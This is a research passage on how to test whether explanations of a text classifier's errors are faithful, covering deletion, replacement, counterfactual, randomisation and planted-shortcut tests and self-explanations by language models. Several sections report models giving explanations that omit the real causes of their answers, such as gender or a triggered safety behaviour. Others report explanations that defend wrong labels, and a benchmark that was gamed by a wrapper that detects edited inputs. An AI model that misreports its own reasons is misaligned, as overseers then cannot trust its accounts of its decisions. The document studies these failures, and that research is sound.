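Both formulas use the predicted label, even when it is wrong. If they used the true label instead, the film review's two probabilities would be swapped, and an explanation would get its worst score for naming "decent".

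The table gives both measures for three possible explanations of the film review's error. The values are calculated from unrounded probabilities, so some differ in the last digit from those calculated from the rounded probabilities.

| Words named | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "decent" | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.95 | −0.33 |
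| "absolutely terrible" | 0.87 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| "overall" | 0.62 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

An explanation that attributes the error to "absolutely terrible" fails, because removing the phrase makes the classifier more confident in its mistake. For the second invented classifier, which relies on "overall", the first and last rows are swapped. These measures can therefore distinguish two classifiers that look identical from the text and the labels.

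The negative sufficiency for "decent" means that the classifier gives "positive" a higher probability from that word alone than from the whole review. This is normal for an error, since the rest of the text contains the evidence for the true label.

Comprehensiveness depends on how confident the classifier was, which matters when comparing errors with correct predictions. It can't exceed the original probability, so its maximum for the film review is 0.62. High confidence can also hide a word's effect. If another review had a total of +4.5, including the same +3.0 from "decent", deleting the word would lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.82, a comprehensiveness of only 0.17. The change in log-odds is 3.0 for both reviews, so it is the better measure for comparing texts.

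DeYoung and colleagues used random word rankings as their control. They removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the results. The table shows comprehensiveness for BERT-based classifiers. FEVER is a set of claims to check against source texts, and e-SNLI is a set of sentence pairs.

| Word ranking | Film reviews | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.437 |
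| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.180 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.081 |

On FEVER, attention scored 0.037, only slightly above the random score of 0.034, which shows why a random baseline is needed. These scores also provide little evidence about errors. The film review classifier had an F1 score of 0.97 on 200 test reviews, so it probably got only about six of them wrong.

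### When the edited text is no longer natural

Deleting words can leave text that nobody would write. "Would never watch again. Absolutely terrible overall. The ending was" is still close to a review, but "decent" alone is not. The classifier may respond to the oddness of the text as well as to the missing words.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can distort the scores. They wrapped a BERT classifier in a program that detects whether a text is whole or cut down. For whole texts, the program returns BERT's usual probabilities. When it detects that the explanation's words have been removed, it sets the probability of the predicted label to zero. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier's accuracy and the explanations of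 whole reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper.

An ordinary classifier has no such detector, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency still assume that it treats fragments the way it treats whole reviews.

A possible remedy is to replace words while keeping the text fluent. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) compared two methods of measuring a word's importance. Input marginalization has BERT suggest replacements for the word and averages the classifier's output over them, while leave-one-out deletes the word and records the change in output. The table shows two tests of these methods on short texts from film reviews. Both tests remove the top-ranked words one by one and track the classifier's confidence, so lower numbers are better.

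| How the test removes words | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Replaces them using BERT | 0.507 | 0.492 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way it does. An earlier study reported that input marginalization was better than leave-one-out, but Pham and colleagues attribute this result to the study's use of the BERT-based test. They found no evidence that input marginalization was better on four other measures. A deletion test can likewise favor a language model's explanation based on LIME scores, since LIME also removes words. A claim is more convincing if it holds up when words are replaced as well as when they are deleted.

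Replacement can also be misleading, because the new word may be the same as the original or have a similar effect on the classifier. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a 98% probability of being the word before "stone", so it mostly puts the original word back. The word then appears unimportant no matter how much the classifier relies on it. In the film review, BERT might fill "The ending was ..." with "good". If "good" also had a weight of +3.0, the probability would stay at 0.62 and "decent" would seem unimportant. Choosing a neutral replacement, such as "passable", avoids this.

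Unnatural text matters more when more of the text is missing. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on long reading passages. LIME's altered copies, which lack about half of their words, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Part of any drop comes from lost meaning rather than unnatural text. Still, the results suggest that deleting "decent" is a fairly safe test, and much safer than keeping only "decent". Using BERT to replace words instead of deleting them improved LIME slightly but consistently on tests that retrain the classifier.

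Retraining a classifier on texts without the important words also makes such texts familiar to it. This can be used to compare attribution methods over a whole dataset, but it cannot check the explanation of a particular error, because the retrained classifier is not the one that made the error.

### More than one cause

A true claim about the cause of an error can fail a deletion test if there were several causes, each strong enough on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as common in neural networks. If the film review also praised the "lovely" music, and "lovely" had a weight of +3.0, the total would be +3.5. Deleting either word would leave +0.5, which is still "positive". Someone who checked only whether the label changed would wrongly conclude that neither word caused the error.

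In this additive case, the effect still shows in the score, because deleting either word lowers the log-odds by 3.0. A real classifier might respond only to the strongest piece of praise, in which case deleting one word would change nothing. Deleting suspicious words in pairs and groups, as well as one at a time, addresses this problem. Deleting both "decent" and "lovely" brings the total to −2.5 and corrects the prediction. A long text has too many groups to test them all, so a failed deletion is weaker evidence against a claim than a successful deletion is for it.

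A successful edit can also mislead. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (Tan, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called the decision changing rate. A program masks the words that an explanation names, and a language model fills the gaps so that the sentiment reverses. The explanation gets credit if the classifier then changes its label. Tan and colleagues used the measure on language models that explain their own decisions, almost all of which were correct.

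When the classifier is wrong, this measure could give a high score to the wrong explanation. Suppose an explanation attributes the error to "absolutely terrible", and the language model has to replace that phrase so that the classifier predicts "negative". It writes "utterly unwatchable", which happens to have a weight of −2.5. The total drops from +0.5 to −0.6 and the prediction becomes correct, so the explanation scores well even though "absolutely terrible" was already moving the total toward "negative". Neutral replacements reduce this risk, as does making the same kind of replacement elsewhere in the text as a control.

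### Inserted words and rebuilt inputs

If an explanation names words from the text, deleting those words can test it, but many explanations use other words or refer to a meaning instead. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) presents two tests for free-text explanations and applies them to versions of T5, a language model, that gave both a prediction and an explanation.

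The counterfactual test inserts a word or short phrase that changes the model's prediction, then checks whether the explanation of the new prediction mentions the inserted text. In one example, the model compared a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral", meaning that the description neither implies nor contradicts the sentence. After the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model answered "contradiction". It explained that a man is not a tall person. This explanation counts as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue".

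The reconstruction test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. One model labeled a pair of sentences "neutral", with the explanation that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" instead, the model predicted that the first sentence implies the second.

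The table shows the share of all test cases in which each test found an unfaithful explanation, across four ways of training the models. CoS-E contains common-sense questions, and ComVE contains pairs of sentences, one of which defies common sense.

| Dataset | Counterfactual test | Reconstruction test |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 31–37% | 8–10% |
| CoS-E | 49–59% | not possible |
| ComVE | 43–52% | 23–40% |

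These rates cover only the cases each test could assess, so they are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. The counterfactual test gives a result only if it finds an insertion that changes the prediction, and trying more insertions could turn up more failures. The reconstruction test needs rules written for each dataset. On e-SNLI, the rules produced a usable input for only 39% to 45% of cases, and 17% to 24% of the explanations for those cases failed.

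The two tests also give different results for the same models, with a much wider gap between e-SNLI and ComVE on the reconstruction test. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) also reports that measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially. Passing one test therefore does not establish faithfulness.

Either test could work with a separate explainer, though using them on misclassified texts is again a proposal. Suppose "honestly" has a weight of −1.0 in the first invented classifier. Changing the last sentence to "The ending was honestly decent" lowers the total to −0.5, so the classifier now correctly predicts "negative". The explainer receives the new text, prediction and scores. It fails the counterfactual test if it writes that the classifier predicted "negative" because the reviewer found the film terrible, without mentioning "honestly".

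That verdict would be too harsh, because "absolutely terrible" pushed the score towards "negative" more than "honestly" did. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can leave out the inserted word and still name other real causes. They also note that an insertion might work by shifting the model's attention to other words, although they expect this to be rare. It is better to ask the explainer why the prediction *changed*. "Honestly" is the only difference between the two reviews, so an answer that leaves it out is wrong.

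A text search can check whether an explanation mentions a word, but it misses paraphrases. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases of the inserted words. Today's language models write more freely than the small T5 model used in that study, so the manual check would need to be repeated for them.

### Predicting the classifier on new texts

An explanation of an error may suggest how the classifier will treat other texts. Simulatability measures how well a reader of the explanation can predict the classifier's output. The natural control is a reader who sees the same texts without the explanation. Atanasova and colleagues credit Hase and colleagues with proposing in 2020 this kind of measure for written explanations.

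The new texts must include some on which common sense and the classifier disagree. The table uses four invented negative reviews and the first invented classifier. One reader has no explanation, another has the correct explanation that "decent" outweighs complaints, and a third has the false explanation that the classifier treats the last sentence as the verdict.

| New review | Classifier | No explanation | "Decent" | Last sentence |
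|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely terrible. The music was decent." | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| "The cast was decent. Would never watch again." | positive | negative | positive | negative |
| "Would never watch again. The cast was passable." | negative | negative | negative | positive |
| "Absolutely terrible overall." | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| Correct guesses | | 2 | 4 | 2 |

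With only the first and last reviews, the false explanation would have scored as well as the true one. The two middle reviews distinguish them because in one, "decent" does not come last, and in the other, the last sentence contains a different word. The test designer should first list the likely rival explanations, then include texts for which they predict different results.

New texts also prevent an explanation from helping readers just by stating the answer, as it could if they had to guess the label of the original review.

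In Yin and Neubig's experiment, contrastive explanations barely helped students guess GPT-2's choices where it was wrong. This is discouraging, but the task was next-word prediction, and the students saw the same inputs that the explanations described. The test described here is still a proposal, and it would use misclassified texts, new inputs and a reader without the explanation.

A language model could act as the reader, which would make it practical to run hundreds of trials. Its prior assumptions about film reviews would affect its answers with or without the explanation, so the trials should measure the difference between the two conditions. A low score still does not prove that an explanation is false, because a correct account of one review may imply very little about others. For example, the classifier might overrate "decent" only after the word "ending".

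### Changing what the explainer is told

The tests so far change the text. Another test keeps the text the same and changes the information in the explainer's prompt, to see whether the explainer's reasons depend on that information. This too is a proposal when applied to explanations of misclassified texts.

The simplest test is to change the stated prediction. An explainer that gives the same reasons for "positive" and for "negative" is not explaining the prediction. Claude came close to this in the experiments of Lungu and Trăușan-Matu, where it corrected the stated label and kept its reasons. If the reasons change with the label, the result is less informative, because a language model can argue for almost any label and both explanations may be rationalisations.

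Dhaini and colleagues illustrate how much an explanation depends on the stated label. They wanted to use examples that a model had misclassified, along with explanations, as worked examples in prompts. They had the model write new explanations for these examples based on the true label, so the explanations do not describe why the model made the mistake.

Shuffling the attribution scores is a sharper test. The real prompt for the film review gives "decent" the only positive score. A shuffled prompt might contain these scores instead:

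> (never watch again, +3.0), (decent, −1.4), (absolutely terrible, −1.1)

The total is still +0.5, so the scores fit the stated prediction. An explainer that follows the scores should now cite "never watch again" as the cause of the error, and may add that this is strange. If it cites "decent" again, it is relying on its own reading of the review. Language models often vary their answers, so the test also requires running the original prompt several times to see how much the reasons change when the prompt stays the same.

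This test concerns only the step from scores to sentences, so it cannot reveal errors in the scores themselves.

Dhaini and colleagues also swapped explanations at random between examples, but they measured whether mismatched explanations in a prompt still helped a model answer correctly. Their results therefore concern the usefulness of explanations rather than their faithfulness.

According to Atanasova and colleagues, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2021) propose checking whether a model's prediction and its explanation are equally robust to noise and depend on the same input words. This check suits a model that explains itself. With a separate explainer, the prediction and the explanation can react to noise differently for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

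### Explaining a randomised classifier

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and applying the same explanation method again. If the method finds equally good explanations in a network that has learned nothing, its findings about the real one are doubtful. A similar problem appeared in the 2009 experiment that gave the paper its name. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately left out a statistical correction to show what could happen without it, and the standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

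The paper applies this control to BERT and 1,000 sentences from IMDB reviews. Small classifiers called probes predicted the sentiment of each sentence from BERT's internal activity. They did clearly better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer was the result statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 randomised copies of BERT, so doing better than guessing did not show that BERT represents sentiment.

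The statistical test counts how often a randomised network does at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of randomised networks)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

To adapt this to written explanations, a researcher could make 20 randomised versions of the classifier that also label the film review "positive", give the explainer each version's scores, and collect the words it names as the cause of the error. The researcher would then delete each set of words from the review and run the real classifier on the result. If the explainer names "decent" whatever the scores are, the deletion lowers the probability by 0.55 for all 20 explanations, as it does for the real one, so p = 21/21 = 1. The real explanation is true and has high comprehensiveness, but the test shows that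 the explainer would have given it for any classifier.

If the explainer follows the scores and the randomised versions put their largest weight on random words, about two of the 20 will point to "decent" by chance. That gives p = 3/21, or 0.14, so even a good explainer cannot pass convincingly on one short review, and the test has to pool many errors.

Pham and colleagues ran a randomisation test on attributions for text. They gave BERT classifiers of film reviews a random final layer and counted how many word scores changed sign. The share was 71% with leave-one-out and 62% with input marginalization. They consider the lower figure a fault of input marginalization, which gives words that BERT can easily guess scores near zero whatever the classifier does. Both figures are hard to interpret, since about half of the signs would change by chance if the old and new scores were unrelated.

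*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that passing a randomisation test is only a minimal requirement. Passing shows that the explanation depends on what the classifier has learned, but the explanation can still be wrong. A closer check would be to see whether the explanations differ between two trained classifiers that make the same mistake for different reasons, like the two invented ones.

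### Planting a shortcut

All of these tests are indirect because, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes, the actual reasoning behind a prediction is usually unknown. An experimenter can avoid this problem by training a classifier with a known flaw and checking whether the explanation reveals that flaw.

To check whether word attributions were faithful, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial examples to three datasets, making each 20% larger. In the simplest version, every added text contained one of two made-up tokens, and that token alone determined the label. In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens together or on their order.

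They then confirmed that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. On new texts with planted tokens, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were right only half the time. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important words, so a faithful attribution should rank them first.

The table gives precision for BERT, which is the share of top-ranked words that were planted ones. The toxic comments come from Wikipedia.

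| Attribution method | SST-2, one token | IMDB, one token | Toxic comments, one token | IMDB, two tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros missed the single planted token in 41% to 71% of texts, so even an accurate description of those scores would often point to the wrong word. Gradient length, the best method in the table, measures how strongly the output responds to a word but not in which direction, so it cannot show which label the word favoured.

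Bastings and colleagues also tried texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, such as a negative review containing the token for "positive", and reported very similar results. Of these tests, this one comes closest to a misclassified text with a known cause, because the classifier uses the shortcut rather than the review's content.

One proposal is to extend the method to written explanations. Made-up tokens would make the test too easy, because a language model might mention one just because it looks odd. Bastings and colleagues note that an ordinary word also works if the training data contain no counterexamples. An experimenter could therefore remove "overall" from every negative training review, add it to many positive ones, and train a new classifier on the result. The experimenter would then find negative reviews that this classifier labels positive, but labels correctly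 when "overall" is removed. The language model would explain each error, and a program would count how often it names "overall" rather than a more natural candidate, like "decent". As a control, the language model would also get the same reviews with scores from a classifier trained on the original data. If it blames "overall" there as well, it did not learn about the shortcut from the scores.

A good result would show that the explainer and its attribution method can find this kind of flaw. It would not confirm the explanation of any error by the original classifier, whose errors may have less tidy causes. The results also may not carry over to slightly harder shortcuts. For an LSTM, an older type of network, multiplying each word's gradient by its input found every planted token in the IMDB reviews, but its precision was 0.35 when the shortcut needed two tokens together.

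## What changes when the classifier is itself a language model?

The explainers discussed so far had to get information about the classifier from outside, through scores or queries. But a language model can also classify the text itself if the prompt lists the labels, and the same model can then explain its own prediction, which is called a self-explanation.

There is good reason to expect a self-explanation to be better informed. Suppose the invented classifier that relies on "overall" is a language model. Its internal activity depends on that word, and it can use that activity if it writes the explanation in the same conversation.

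A language model that explains its own classification doesn't necessarily use information about how it reached the label. Language models learn to explain from text that people wrote and from people's ratings of their answers, and neither shows whether an explanation matches what happened inside the model. The wrong label is also already in the conversation when the explanation begins, so the most natural continuation is to defend it, and language models can do that convincingly. Telling the model that it was wrong may only make it justify the true label instead.

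### Comparing explanations with word weights

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compares how the language model DeepSeek-R1 explains its wrong and correct predictions. Patil prompted it for a label and an explanation on 25,000 IMDB reviews, 7,458 AG News items and 70,000 short descriptions from WikiOntology, which sorts things into categories such as albums, companies and films. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 96.5% of the IMDB reviews, 84.7% of the AG News items and 96.9% of the WikiOntology descriptions correctly.

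Since the words that DeepSeek-R1 relied on are unknown, Patil instead used words that mattered to two simple linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, trained on the same tasks. In a linear classifier, each word's contribution to a label is its weight for that label times a score for how prominent the word is in the text. Patil took the five words with the largest positive contributions ("supporting") and the five with the largest negative ones ("contradicting"), then measured what share of each group the explanation mentioned. The table gives the average shares for logistic regression.

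| Dataset | Supporting, correct predictions | Supporting, wrong predictions | Contradicting, correct predictions | Contradicting, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| AG News | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| IMDB | 0.277 | 0.212 | 0.130 | 0.198 |

On all three datasets, explanations of errors mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones. The pattern was the same with the support vector machine, and with three or seven words instead of five.

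The WikiOntology figures are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. At 96.9% accuracy, the classifier should make about 2,200 errors. But the 95% interval for the difference in supporting words runs from 0.143 to 0.280, which is so wide that it implies at most about 200 errors, even if the shares varied as much as possible. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Patil concludes that explanations of errors more often highlight misleading cues, and that explanations follow the evidence in the text rather than being purely after-the-fact stories. The data don't support the second conclusion, because a model that had no information about its own decision and only generated a justification for its label would also mention the strongest words in the text. A useful control would be to have a different model justify the same labels and to count the words in its justifications the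 same way.

### Contradicting which label?

The claim about misleading cues depends on what "contradicting" means, and the paper uses the term inconsistently. In most places, a contradicting word is evidence against the label DeepSeek-R1 predicted, but in the description of the experiments, it is evidence against the label the linear classifier predicted.

The difference matters when the two models disagree. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 labels the film review "positive" and explains that the reviewer found the ending decent, while the linear classifier labels it "negative" because of the complaints. "Decent" supports DeepSeek-R1's label but contradicts the linear classifier's, so under the linear classifier's definition the explanation cites contradicting evidence, even though it only gives a reason for DeepSeek-R1's label.

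This could produce the whole pattern. Take an invented case with two labels, where explanations always mention 50% of the words that favour the language model's label and 10% of the words against it, whether the label is right or wrong. Suppose the linear classifier agrees with 90% of the language model's correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. Measured against the linear classifier's label, the shares are then

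- for correct predictions, 46% of supporting words (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10) and 14% of contradicting words;
- for wrong predictions, 34% of supporting words (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10) and 26% of contradicting words.

The explanations behave identically in both cases, but they appear to cite more contradicting evidence when the prediction is wrong.

Another of Patil's experiments suggests that the contradicting words were indeed those that opposed the linear classifier's label. Patil removed supporting, contradicting or random words from the AG News items and had DeepSeek-R1 classify them again. Its accuracy was 85.4% without the random words, 84.8% without the supporting words and 87.7% without the contradicting ones. Compared with removing random words, removing contradicting words corrected 270 errors and caused 98 new ones. If those words had been evidence against DeepSeek-R1's own label, removing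 them should have strengthened its mistakes. The result makes sense if they opposed the linear classifier's label and that label was often right. (It would also make sense if they opposed the true label, which is how the paper's discussion describes them.)

The removal experiment is more informative about errors than the word counts are. DeepSeek-R1 made about 1,090 errors when random words were missing, and removing the contradicting words corrected about 270 of them, or a quarter. Those words probably helped cause these errors. The next step is to check whether DeepSeek-R1's explanations of the corrected errors had named the words whose removal corrected them, which Patil does not report. Patil states that the measure captures agreement with an outside source of evidence, not faithfulness to the language model's own reasoning.

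### Features that the text doesn't have

An explanation that cites a feature the text lacks is almost certainly unfaithful, unless the model misread the text. Even an explanation that cites words in the text may be unfaithful.

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, had six language models judge whether a person or a language model had written a text, and explain each answer. The best model, GPT-4o, had an average F1 score of only 65 out of 100. Three of the researchers then judged whether the explanations were accurate, and sorted the inaccurate ones by type of fault. One type was hallucination, which means citing features that the text lacked or contradicted.

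The table covers the three models for which these details were published. The first two columns are calculated from the published counts for 100 machine-written and 100 human-written texts per model.

| Model | Inaccurate explanations, correct predictions | Inaccurate explanations, wrong predictions | Hallucinations among the inaccurate, correct predictions | Hallucinations among the inaccurate, wrong predictions |
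|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 83% | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 38% | 80% | 6.1% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 33% | 80% | 6.3% | 9.9% |

The high rates of inaccurate explanations for wrong predictions are unsurprising, because each such explanation is an argument for a false conclusion. These rates also reveal little about whether the explanations are faithful. In one example, a model decided that a text containing "The book were interesting" was machine-written because of its grammatical errors. Ji and colleagues count this explanation as faulty, since people make such errors too. But if the model relied on the grammar, the explanation is faithful, and it is what someone investigating the mistake would want to know.

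Hallucinations are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, and all three models hallucinated more when they were wrong. But the numbers are small: GPT-4o gave 48 inaccurate explanations of errors in this sample, so 10.9% would be about five of them. Some of the judgements are also debatable. One model called a text repetitive because it kept mentioning gravitational waves, and the researchers treat the repetition as invented, although the text does contain the phrase twice in two sentences.

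Part of the problem may be the forced choice between two labels. When the researchers added "undecided" as a third option, the proportion of explanation errors fell by 13.3%. But they also changed the true label to "undecided" for texts they considered impossible to tell apart, so the two versions of the task are not strictly comparable.

### Four tests of self-explanations

Four further studies tested whether self-explanations are faithful, and they reached different conclusions. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared what explanations mention with what changes the answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* had models edit a text so that their own prediction would change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured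 whether explanations help predict a model's answers to similar questions.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matton and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 questions about social judgements; 30 medical exam questions | Correlation between effect and mentions: 0.56 to 0.75; 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Seven open models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Film review sentences; financial tweets; school mathematics; three others | Edits that gave the intended answer: 42% to 99%; 65% to 88%; 0% to 13% |
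| *An Empirical Study* | Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, 1 to 72 billion parameters | Film reviews; sentence pairs | Edits that changed the prediction: 3% to 94%; 21% to 95% |
| Mayne and colleagues | 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Seven datasets of tabular records, rewritten as text | Explanations removed 11% to 37% of wrong guesses about the model |

None of the four studies reports its main results separately for correct and wrong predictions, so they show how faithful self-explanations are overall but not how faithful they are when the classifier is wrong.

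### Causes that explanations leave out

Matton and colleagues give a simple example of an omission. GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations mentioned gender.

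To measure this on a larger scale, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The tested model answered each version 50 times. A concept's effect is how far the distribution of answers shifts, and its mention rate is how often the explanations give it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across concepts, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answers.

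One question described a rich man and a low-income man who were helping at a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. For GPT-4o, the figures were:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The activity they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations always cited the concept that hardly mattered and never cited the one that did. The correlation for these three concepts is −0.5, but the published score is −0.34 because the statistical model also uses information from the other questions.

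GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question was ambiguous instead of choosing between the two men. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently triggered a safety behavior, refusing to judge people by social group, and the explanations didn't reveal this. In one of the medical questions, the patient's mental state on arrival had a larger effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers than any other concept, but its explanations never mentioned it.

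GPT-3.5 scored higher than the two newer models on both sets of questions, but this ranking is uncertain. On the social questions, the 90% intervals for GPT-3.5 (0.42 to 1.00) and GPT-4o (0.24 to 0.86) overlap widely. The individual cases are more convincing than the averages. They also matter for explaining errors, because someone reading GPT-3.5's explanations to learn why it had picked the wrong nurse would look for the fault in age and skills. The models had reasoned in writing before they answered the social questions, so reasoning first doesn't prevent such omissions.

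### Can a model change its own prediction?

If a language model can accurately explain why it chose a label, it should also be able to edit the text so that it chooses a different one. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested this by having seven models classify a text, rewrite it to get a specified different answer, and then classify the rewrite. On film review sentences, six of the seven models got the intended label at least 84% of the time. On school mathematics, where the models had to change a problem so that its answer would be a given number, none succeeded more than 13% of the time.

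The results often changed when the third step still included the earlier conversation. On the mathematics problems, the success rate of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 0% to 86%. The rewritten problems were the same in both cases, so the model was presumably repeating the requested answer instead of solving them. On film review sentences, the success rate of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92% to 54%. A check of a self-explanation should therefore run the classifier in a new conversation that doesn't include its earlier answer or the request for an edit.

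*An Empirical Study* found that larger models make successful edits much more often. On film reviews, the share of successful edits rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Across both tasks, the share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also tended to do better in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' table, although they write that smaller models did. With the plain prompt and a new conversation, the larger model of a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in 5.

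Both studies also asked the model to name the words behind its prediction before editing them. In *An Empirical Study*, this usually moved the edits closer to the words human annotators had marked as important. It raised the share of successful edits in 11 of 20 settings and lowered it in the other 9, including both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models. Asking for reasons first can therefore make an explanation look more human without making it more faithful. This is a particular risk on a misclassified input, because the words people mark are reasons for the true label.

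High success rates on film reviews are weak evidence of self-knowledge, since language models also did well at changing a separate classifier's predictions on those reviews. Neither study compared a model's edits of its own inputs with another model's edits of the same inputs, so the results don't show that a model has special knowledge of itself.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

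Mayne and colleagues did make such a comparison. They turned tabular records into short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease, and had a model give a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five other language models then guessed how it would answer for a similar record that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of wrong guesses that the explanation removes:

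gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose the guesses are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it. The gain is then 0.07 / 0.25, or 28%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A gain of 100% was impossible because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36% and the highest possible was about 78%.

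To test for self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the top three models of each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
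| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The differences are small but consistent, and all are statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues take them as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The table also shows that this knowledge adds little, since another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of a self-explanation's benefit can therefore come from another capable model that reaches the same answer.

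These results are compatible with the omissions that Matton and colleagues found, because an explanation can help predict most changes and still omit one important cause. In Mayne's study, the gain varied from 43% on diabetes records to 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. After the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five guessing models to the wrong answer.

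It is unclear whether the small advantage of self-explanations holds for errors. In an initial experiment, explanations were more useful when the model's stated confidence was higher. If models state lower confidence when they are wrong, their explanations of errors may be less useful than average. Most of the seven datasets have true labels, so a researcher could repeat the comparison using only records that two models misclassified in the same way, and swap the models' explanations. If a model's own explanation still predicted its behaviour better than the other model's did, that would be direct evidence that the model has information about its mistake that the other lacks.

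### Training a model to describe itself

The models in these studies had no special training in explaining themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training helps, and whether it helps more when a model explains itself than when another model explains it. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, along with several other models, to describe the internal features of the original Llama-3.1-8B, which they kept fixed. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that occurs in response to a particular kind of input, such as city names. Each explainer received the pattern itself, not just the text, and learned from tens of thousands of existing descriptions.

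The table gives two scores out of 100. The first measures how well the explainer's descriptions of new features agree with the existing ones. The second measures how well its descriptions predict the activity of complete internal states, which were not part of the training.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Complete internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
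| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with its internal activity aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
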